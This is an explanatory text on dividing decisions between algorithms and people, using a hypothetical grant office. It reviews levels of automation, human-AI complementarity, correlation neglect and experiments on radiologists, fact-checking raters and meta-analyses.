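# Dividing Decisions Between Algorithms and People

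## The three roles an algorithm can take in a decision

An algorithm can give people information, recommend an answer to them, or settle the case itself. The designer has to choose one of these roles and decide which steps the software performs, which steps staff perform, and whose answer stands when they differ. Engineers call this problem function allocation. It goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, working on air traffic control, compared what people do well with what machines do well. Later work dealt with cockpits, power plants and undersea robots. Many tax offices, hospitals, banks and courts now use algorithms when sorting large numbers of cases. The algorithm there is more often a statistical model that estimates how likely something is to be true of a case.

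The choice of role affects how many decisions are correct and how well people can oversee the algorithm, meaning notice when it is wrong and correct or stop it. An arrangement can improve one of these while making the other worse.

### An office with 10,000 cases

A hypothetical public office receives 10,000 applications for a home-heating grant and must classify each applicant as eligible or ineligible. A full investigation of income and household would settle any case, but the office cannot afford to investigate them all, so it has trained a model on past applications that it did investigate. For each new application, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant is eligible. A real model would produce many different scores, but this example uses only four.

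| Score | Applications | Eligible in fact | Ineligible in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 4,750 | 5,250 |

These scores are calibrated, meaning they match the actual rates of eligibility. Of the 2,000 applications with a score of 0.70, exactly 70% come from eligible people. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every application a score of 0.475 would also be calibrated, since 4,750 of the 10,000 applicants are eligible, but it would not help the office distinguish eligible applicants from ineligible ones.

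To turn scores into answers, the office needs a threshold at or above which it approves an application. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves the 5,000 applications in the two upper groups, including 750 from ineligible applicants, which are false positives. It refuses the other 5,000, including 500 from eligible people, which are false negatives. That makes 1,250 errors, so 87.5% of cases are decided correctly. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.2, false negatives fall to 200 and false positives rise to 1,450. At 0.9, false positives fall to 150 and false negatives rise to 1,900.

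### What the staff see and do

In the first role, the model gives a caseworker information but does not recommend a decision. The caseworker opens an application and sees the form, the attached documents and the score, say 0.70, perhaps with a note of which entries raised or lowered it. The caseworker reads the file, gives the score whatever weight seems right, and decides. Instead of producing a score, software in this role could fetch the applicant's tax record or flag that the household size on the form differs from the one in the population register.

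If the model recommends, the office has already set a threshold, and the same application arrives marked "approve". The caseworker can confirm or change the answer. A change is an override, which is a person's rejection of what the algorithm recommended or decided. Suppose staff override 400 of the 10,000 recommendations, and the model was wrong in 250 of those cases and right in 150. The overrides remove 250 errors and add 150, so the total number of errors falls from 1,250 to 1,150. To tell whether staff are helping, the office therefore has to know how many overrides were correct, not just how many there were.

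When the model decides, the software compares the score with the threshold and sends the letter. No caseworker opens the file unless the applicant complains or the office pulls it for a check. Staff instead set the threshold, hear appeals and inspect samples. An office can also mix the roles. For example, the software could decide the 7,000 applications scored 0.05 or 0.95, where it makes 350 errors, and staff could decide the 3,000 in between.

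### Four functions and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way of describing such arrangements. It divides what a system does into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the grant office, acquiring information means fetching the tax record, analysing it means computing the score, selecting an action means choosing between approval and refusal, and carrying it out means sending the letter and the money. A model that informs leaves the selection to the caseworker, however much the first two functions are automated. The last function can be automated even if caseworkers make every decision themselves, as when software pays the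 grant as soon as they approve it.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge an arrangement first by how it affects the performance of the people in it, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. They reasoned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

For the degrees of automation there is an older scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a report on undersea robots. It concerns mainly the selection of an action. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reproduced a version in the automation chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard. In shortened form, with the three roles set beside it:

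| Level | What the system does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | None, or information |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | Information |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Information, close to recommendation |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves | Recommendation |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Decision |
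| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Decision |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Decision |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Decision |
| 10 | Acts without human involvement | Decision |

The three roles match this scale only roughly. A bare score counts as level 1 because it proposes no action, even though the model has done most of the analysis. Level 3 hardly exists in the grant office, where there are only two possible answers and narrowing them down means picking one. Level 6 is awkward to place because a caseworker can in principle stop a refusal letter within 48 hours, but the letter goes out if nobody opens the file, so this level belongs with the cases where the algorithm decides.

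The FAA's rule for using the scale is that automation should go no further than level 4, suggesting a preferred action, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. The rule applies to whole tasks, but in the grant office uncertainty varies from one application to the next. A single level for all 10,000 applications would treat the applicant at 0.95 like the applicant at 0.30.

### The dispute over the scale

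Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposed separate axes for the amount of automation and the amount of human control. He argued that more automation necessarily means less human control only when both are placed on a single scale from manual to automatic. A surgical robot is high on both axes because it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. An airbag must be high on automation and low on human control because nobody could intervene in time. Playing the piano involves little automation and a lot of human control.

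The same objection applies to offices. Two offices can both be at level 4 on the scale even though caseworkers in one have far more control than those in the other. In the first, caseworkers can see which entries produced the score, phone the applicant, and report a pattern of errors to someone who can change the threshold. In the second, they have only a "confirm" button and ninety seconds per case. An office at level 7 may well have more control than the second office if it checks a large sample of decisions and reverses its mistakes promptly.

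A different complaint is that levels predict little about how skilled people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reexamined a pooled analysis of 18 experiments and found that only four had used participants who were not students. To these they added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance, which can run from −1 to 1, was 1 in a study of airline pilots, about −0.8 in a study of military personnel working outside their speciality, and zero in the other three. With only five studies and very different tasks, the result mostly shows how little anyone had tested professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite airlines that began with policies built on strict levels and gave them up, because pilots combine autopilot,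 autothrottle and other features in ways that can't be ranked from less to more automated.

Defenders of the scale have answered in several ways. Sheridan's own reply concedes a good deal. According to Sheridan's textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and the 1978 report never intended them as guidance for design. Communications of the ACM's *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article attacking the similar levels now in use for self-driving cars, quotes Sheridan to the same effect: they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, held that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others would meet some of the doubts about its use in design. To a later paper in which Jamieson and Skraaning pressed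 their case, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a missing effect in that data was no proper test. (The "lumberjack effect" is the claim that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails.)

David Kaber, whose 2018 article set off much of this exchange, defended levels of automation as convenient and as the best that researchers had to offer designers. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) recommended using them mainly in the concept phase of a project, to list feasible divisions of work, and relying more on other methods as the design becomes detailed. Jamieson and Skraaning similarly observed that the abstraction may not survive beyond conceptual design. Both sides can accept the levels as a vocabulary for who does what. The three roles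 are limited in the same way, since a designer can learn from the label "recommendation" where the proposed answer comes from, but not whether the person receiving it has the time, the facts and the authority to reject it.

### Why people stay in the pipeline

A decision pipeline is the series of steps from gathering facts about a case to acting on it. Software could in principle run the grant office's entire pipeline. There are four reasons to keep people in it, and only the first is mainly about accuracy. People know facts that the model lacks, make value judgements, answer for the result, and can notice when the system has failed.

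The right threshold depends on the office's values. Approving an application with score *p* has a 1 − *p* chance of being a wrongful grant, and refusing it has a *p* chance of being a wrongful refusal. If the office considers leaving an eligible household without heating three times as bad as paying an ineligible one, it should approve whenever 1 − *p* is less than 3*p*, or *p* is above 0.25. The 1,000 applications at 0.30 now pass. Wrongful refusals drop by 300, wrongful grants rise by 700, and the share of correct decisions falls from 87.5% to 83.5%. By the office's own values this is an improvement, because 300 refusals at triple weight outweigh 700 grants. Somebody has to choose and defend the triple weight, since it can't be found in the data, but that person doesn't need to review individual applications.

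Who answers for the result is a separate matter. The FAA standard forbids designs that take the user out of command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. In some settings the law also requires a human decision. But making people responsible does little good if they lack the means to exercise that responsibility. When Walter Huang, an engineer, died in a Tesla that hit a highway barrier in 2018, the company denied responsibility, arguing that he knew Autopilot was imperfect and must have been inattentive. The article in Communications of the ACM objects that manufacturers sell drivers the fantasy of being a passenger at times but treat them as fully liable throughout. A caseworker who signs hundreds of recommendations a day without time to read the files is in much the same position.

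People can also notice that something has gone wrong with the system as a whole. Shneiderman recalls Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks well at first. Its programmers had not foreseen how search algorithms and users' behaviour would change, so the predictions became inaccurate and Google withdrew the site. In the grant office, a new form that asked for monthly instead of annual income would be enough to cause a similar failure. Most applicants would look poor, and the model would go on producing scores of 0.95 as before. A caseworker might notice the problem within a morning. This protects accuracy too, but an ordinary accuracy test would not measure this ability, because the test cases would contain no such breakdown. The office also can't take the ability for granted. Mica Endsley writes in *From Here to Autonomy* that the more reliable an automated system becomes, the less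 its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to manage a takeover when one is needed.

The model uses only the entries on the form, while a caseworker may have read the attached letter about a job lost last week or spoken to the applicant. Staff could use that knowledge to correct some of the model's 1,250 errors. But they could also overrule the model where it was right, and people working with an algorithm often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

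## When a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone

A person and an algorithm show complementarity when together they do better than either does alone. Suppose the grant office's caseworkers would decide 1,500 of the 10,000 applications wrongly without the model, and the model alone makes 1,250 errors. If caseworkers who see the model's output make 1,400 errors, the model has helped them, but the office would have made fewer errors by using the model alone. They show complementarity only if caseworkers using the model make fewer than 1,250 errors.

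Whether a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone depends on how much new information the algorithm gives the person and how well the person uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that separates these two influences.

### Added value and the loss from misuse

Someone who knows nothing about individual cases gives them all the same answer, and this policy has some expected loss, such as the number of errors. The value of a signal S, written v(S), is how much the best possible use of S would reduce that loss, so no one can gain more than v(S) from the signal.

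Let A be the algorithm's signal and H everything the person knows about the case. The algorithm's value alone is v(A). Its added value to someone who already knows H is

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H),

where v(A,H) is the value of having both. In the grant office, refusing everyone would produce 4,750 errors. The model's scores reduce this to 1,250, so v(A) is 3,500 errors avoided. The caseworkers get down to 1,500 on their own, so v(H) is 3,250, assuming they make the best use of what they know. If ideal use of both sources would leave 800 errors, v(A,H) is 3,950 and v(A|H) is 700. The same scores are worth 3,500 to an office without staff and 700 to one with these caseworkers.

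Real caseworkers won't make ideal use of both. Amin and colleagues therefore write the gain from assistance as

gain = v(A|H) − loss from misusing the signal.

If caseworkers who see the scores make 1,150 errors, misuse accounts for 350 of them and the gain is 700 − 350 = 350. If they make 1,600, misuse accounts for 800, and they do worse than they would have without the scores. With a plain count of errors, this is just arithmetic, but for squared error and some related measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that the misuse term equals the average distance between the person's answer and the best answer available from the same information.

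To get the best answer by combining their own judgment with an algorithm's, a person would have to know how reliable each is and when the two tend to be wrong together. Few people know all this about a colleague, let alone about software.

An algorithm's added value can be much larger than v(A), its value when used alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an algorithm each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease. The algorithm flags 700 of them and 9,990 healthy people, so a person it flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill, and the same is true of the doctor. Suppose treatment makes sense only when that chance is above 50%. Then neither signal alone can justify treating anyone, so each is worth nothing by itself. But if the two err independently, both will flag 490 of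 the sick and only about 100 of the healthy. Someone flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill, which is high enough to justify treatment.

At the other extreme, an algorithm may summarise an X-ray that a specialist has already read. The summary could be very useful to a novice but add almost nothing for the specialist. Amin and colleagues show that the ratio of v(A|H) to v(A) can be any number from zero upwards. An algorithm's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to its value as an assistant.

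### Overlap and double counting

The figure of 83.1% holds only if the two flags are independent. If the doctor and the algorithm react to the same shadow on the same X-ray and flag exactly the same people, the second flag adds nothing and the chance of illness stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1% and treat 10,690 people, 9,990 of them healthy.

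The mistake of treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann documented it in experiments on how people form beliefs, and Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported it among radiologists using an algorithm.

Amin and colleagues measure how much evidence the person and the algorithm share by treating the evidence about a case as many small, independent clues. The overlap coefficient λ (lambda) is the fraction of the algorithm's clues that the person also has. If a score rests on ten facts about a household and the caseworker already knows six of them, λ is 0.6. The caseworker may also know any number of facts that the algorithm lacks.

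In this picture, an algorithm improves by collecting more clues, which need not change how much its clues overlap with what people know. If caseworkers know 60% of what is in the office's records and the algorithm draws its clues at random from those records, they will already know about 60% of its clues, whether it has collected a hundred or a thousand. The overlap does change if the office connects a new data source or staff start looking at different things. A designer can also try to reduce it. Amin and colleagues recommend training algorithms to predict what people miss, since getting better at what people already know adds little.

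### Three patterns as the algorithm improves

Amin and colleagues then work out who does best as the algorithm improves, assuming that the person's only mistake is to neglect correlation completely. The task is to estimate a number, such as a household's income, and the loss is the squared error. They measure the quality of each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors.

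In their illustrations the person's precision is 1, and so is that of the background knowledge that everybody shares. The person alone then has an expected loss of 1/2. An algorithm with precision τ (tau) has a loss of 1/(1 + τ) alone. The assisted person's loss is

1/(2 + τ) + 2λτ/(2 + τ)².

The first term is what the loss would be if the two sources really were independent. The second is the price of overlap, partly because shared clues contain less new information and partly because the person counts them twice. Comparing the three losses gives the best arrangement at each precision:

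| Overlap | Best to withhold the signal | Best to show it to the person | Best to let the algorithm decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | Precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When less than half of the algorithm's information overlaps with the person's, even a weak algorithm helps someone who counts the shared information twice. The pair does better than either alone until the algorithm is about one and a half times as precise as the person.

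With intermediate overlap, a weak algorithm harms the decisions of someone who neglects the correlation between its clues and their own. For example, with an overlap of 0.67 and an algorithm precision of 0.3, someone who allowed for the shared clues could use the algorithm to reduce the loss from 0.500 to 0.491, an added value of 0.009. For someone who neglects the correlation, misuse adds 0.020 to the loss, bringing it to 0.511. That person would do better without the algorithm, even though its signal is informative and correctly labelled with its own precision. Once the algorithm's precision passes 0.68, its new information outweighs the double counting.

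When the overlap is above 0.75, showing the signal to the person is never the best choice. The office should let either the person or the algorithm decide alone, whichever is more precise. The exact boundary depends on the two precisions that the example sets to 1.

### Whether automation eventually wins

In all three rows the algorithm eventually does best alone, and Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable as AI improves if people's use of AI stagnates. In their model, a person neglects correlation just as completely no matter how good the algorithm is or how long they have used it.

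The result does not hold without that assumption. Someone who allowed correctly for overlap would never do worse than the algorithm, and would do better if they had any relevant clue that it lacked. In the row for intermediate overlap, automation becomes the best option at a precision of 1.10, but the algorithm does not have all the person's clues until 1.49. Between those two points, automation is best only because the person, who still knows something useful, combines the evidence badly. Training, or a display that separates new information from what the caseworker has already seen, could change the precision at which automation becomes the best option.

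The conclusion also holds only if the algorithm can become precise enough. Amin and colleagues let it collect clues only from a pool it can access, and that pool may run out. If the office's records could never support a precision above 1.2, an algorithm with an overlap of 0.45 would never reach the 1.55 at which it should decide alone. A caseworker can stay useful indefinitely by knowing what applicants explain on the phone, if nobody writes it down.

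In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers tested how closely real people resemble the person in the model. They adapted the model to choices between two answers and added a measure of trust, the weight people give to the AI's evidence relative to the weight it deserves. Their data came from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and then saw a response from one of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

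The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI. They gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. Overlap was also low, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, though it reached roughly 0.20 in mathematics. In this version of the model, a person who neglects correlation and gives the AI full weight can be harmed once overlap exceeds 0.5. At the low trust that Kong and colleagues measured, harm becomes possible only above about 0.86. Overlap in the experiment was far below that level, so the results don't show whether withholding AI help is ever best in practice. Finding out would require a test with high overlap, such as one in which specialists read the same images as the algorithm.

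In Kong and colleagues' experiment, workers assisted by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone (88.4%). Workers assisted by Llama were right 79.5% of the time and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers took its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, which still left the pair slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers had been. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read and judge Llama's reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. If so, telling people to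 trust an algorithm more could reduce accuracy when the algorithm is weak.

### What the experiments add up to

The best-known summary of the earlier evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

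Combinations of a person and an algorithm did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Which comparison matters depends on an organisation's options. If the law requires a caseworker to decide, the office needs to know whether the model improves the caseworker's decisions. If the office is free to automate, it should also consider whether the caseworker or the model would do better alone.

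The averages combine very different results. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Two of the experiments, by Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues, illustrate this difference with the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. People identified birds correctly in 81% of images alone and in 90% with the AI. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, their accuracy was 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%.

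Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The model of Amin and colleagues predicts much the same pattern for a different reason: a person who always makes the same mistake in combining evidence will do better than a modest algorithm but worse than a strong one. The meta-analysis can't be used to choose between these explanations because the experiments did not measure overlap.

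Results also depended on the type of task. Compared with the better of the two alone, the person and AI together did worse at choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) and better at creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). Only 34 results concerned creation, and the true average for those tasks could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In more than 95% of the arrangements they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

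These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the systems predate current language models. The shortfall may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023.

A more basic objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants came for one session, had no practice and handled about 30 cases. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers as they went along. The combination's g against the better of the person or algorithm alone was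 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it.

The difference between results with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations, g was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, although the second figure is based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. This makes sense if people need to see outcomes to tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds good.

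Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. None of the studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. In three datasets, Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case, and found that participants learned to side with a stronger AI when they had informative signals. That counts against the assumption that human use of AI stagnates, but learning to side with the AI only brings people up to its level, and to exceed it they have to learn when it is wrong.

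Feedback is also harder to get in an office than in a laboratory. If the grant office refuses an application, it normally never learns whether the applicant was eligible. Caseworkers could learn from appeals, but the people who appeal are not typical of everyone refused. To give staff representative feedback, the office would have to investigate a random sample of cases fully and show them the results.

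Newer systems have not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), using almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by a g of 0.53. Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced this gap to 0.20.

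AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The 171 results could also be unrepresentative, because researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone when they expect it to do well. In this analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, but it fits the theory, because dividing the work reduces the need to merge two opinions based on the same evidence.

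In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with a language model averaged 82% on diagnostic problems when they gave an opinion first and 85% when the model did. Clinicians with their usual resources averaged 75%. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. For their review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies and could pool only two of them to estimate diagnostic accuracy. That estimate was too imprecise to show whether the models helped or harmed.

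Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, also analysed ChatBench but concluded that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, the reverse of what Kong and colleagues found. Riedl and Weidmann put the model's own accuracy at 71%, while Kong and colleagues put it at 88.4%. The choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. Kong and colleagues kept only exchanges in which the AI recommended a definite answer, while Riedl and Weidmann used the model's score when it worked through the questions by itself. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff improve the results has to run the algorithm alone on the same cases, in the form in which it would operate.

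Riedl and Weidmann also found that people improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers. They estimated people's skill at working with AI separately from their skill at solving problems alone, and at least 38% of the variation in skill at working with AI was unrelated to skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from it, although they were no better at answering the questions by themselves.

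The ChatBench participants could question the AI and ask it to try again. Riedl and Weidmann compared them with 1,621 people in an older experiment who received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. The people in the older experiment gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who received no advice.

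## Giving the person information

People who receive a ready-made answer often follow it when it is wrong. A designer can avoid proposing an answer and supply only material for the decision. In the grant office, the software could do this in at least five ways:

| What the software supplies | Example | What the caseworker still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | A score of 0.70 | How much the score adds to what the file already shows, and how likely is likely enough |
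| Selected facts | Three of the sixty entries on the form | Whether these facts settle the case, and what the other entries might change |
| Retrieved evidence | The tax record, or a passage from a landlord's letter | Whether the source is reliable, up to date and about the right person |
| Similar cases | Ten past applications that the office investigated, with the results | Whether they resemble this one in the ways that matter |
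| An explanation | "Low income and a large household raised the score" | Whether the reasons are true of this household, and whether they justify the score |

Showing a caseworker a probability nearly gives away the model's recommendation, since the caseworker can guess it from a score of 0.95. Explaining a score also doesn't show that the score is right. If an applicant entered monthly income in the box for annual income, the note "low income raised the score" would be accurate, but the score would still be wrong.

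### Probabilities for radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested what happens when experts see a probability. They asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI's probability that each medical condition was present, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

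Most of the radiologists (159) never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. The other 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings show how the same radiologist diagnosed the same X-ray with and without the AI.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its probabilities with the radiologists' own estimates would have raised that figure to 86%.

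The radiologists did not get that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's and slowed them down by about 4%, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help: it brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict. (The specialists had read the history too, which may favour radiologists who saw it.)

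The average effect of the AI was close to zero because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. It helped when the probability it gave was near zero, which nearly ruled the condition out, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It made radiologists less accurate when the probability it gave was in the middle range, or when they had already been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two mistakes, using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They describe a radiologist's estimate after seeing the AI as

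log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without AI).

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. In the version that fits the radiologists best, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also showed correlation neglect, treating that evidence as entirely new even though it came from the X-ray they had just read.

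Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on one patient's scan and puts the chance at 40%, while the AI reports 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, it looks like evidence for the condition. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence, and gives it the estimated weight of 0.26, will go from 40% to about 50%, higher than either estimate. But if the AI's 30% rests on the same shadow, it is probably a reason for the radiologist to go below 40%.

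Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused the harm by itself, because a radiologist who underweighted correctly measured evidence would still move in the right direction, but not far enough. According to the model, radiologists who neglect the overlap move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's probabilities did make the radiologists less accurate.

This is why Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. When the AI gives a condition a probability near zero, radiologists improve if they see that probability, but the AI alone does better still. When the probability is intermediate, radiologists do better without seeing it. For a cloudy area in the lung, a common finding, the best policy leaves almost every case to the AI if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, assuming a radiologist's reading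 costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence.

The AI in this experiment was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that outputs only probabilities. A current system can describe what it found and answer questions about it, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for generative AI. The radiologists also had only instructions and fifty example patients to learn how the tool behaves, so the experiment can't show what longer training with feedback would do. Like Amin and colleagues, Moehring, interviewed by Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, proposed training AI on what people miss. The gain from clinical history suggests that this could work,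 since the history contained information that the X-ray did not.

### Evidence without a verdict

A designer can also leave out the probability and show only the material behind it. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), compared this with fuller kinds of help. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

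The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, less often than people working without help. One group of raters had no assistance, and nine others saw different parts of the assistant's output.

Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only kind of help that produced a statistically significant improvement. Where the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have found useful pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from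 them.

Raters who saw both the assistant's reasoning and its verdicts did best when it was right, at 84% to 86%, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with reasoning or a confidence figure led to over-reliance, which means following the algorithm when it is wrong. Showing a verdict alone did not clearly have this effect. The explanation seems to have made wrong verdicts more convincing. This fits the review by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations were associated with better results only in studies that let people find out the right answers.

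Two other displays avoided over-reliance but didn't help either. One showed search results without selected quotations. The other showed a debate, with one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate contained about twice as much text as any other display, and raters may have ignored it.

Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences and used the majority vote of raters who were given quotations on these 280. This made 91.3% of all verdicts correct, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help. Some of the raters in this round had taken part before, so practice may account for part of the gain.

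By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer improved raters' decisions on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made those decisions worse. An office that tests a display on new staff therefore needs to test it again once those staff have experience.

A model can also offer people several answers instead of one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, including Jain, 2026) tested this with 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Some tested factual knowledge or reasoning, and others asked raters to judge behaviour, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Raters saw up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale and no sign of which one the model preferred. Overall accuracy, based on the most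 common answer of three raters, hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

Raters rarely chose the right answer when the model had ranked it below a wrong one. They did so 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about values. They did not know the ranking, so they can't have been deferring to it. The model's preferred answer may have come with a more persuasive rationale, or the wrong answers the model ranked highly may also have seemed plausible to people. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison between assisted and unassisted raters does not establish cause and effect.

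Unassisted people were right and the model wrong on only 12.7% of Shi and colleagues' questions, and on 8.9% of the items in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). But these are the model errors that an organisation employs people to catch. A display can make people worse at catching them without changing average accuracy, so a test that reports only the average will not detect the harm.

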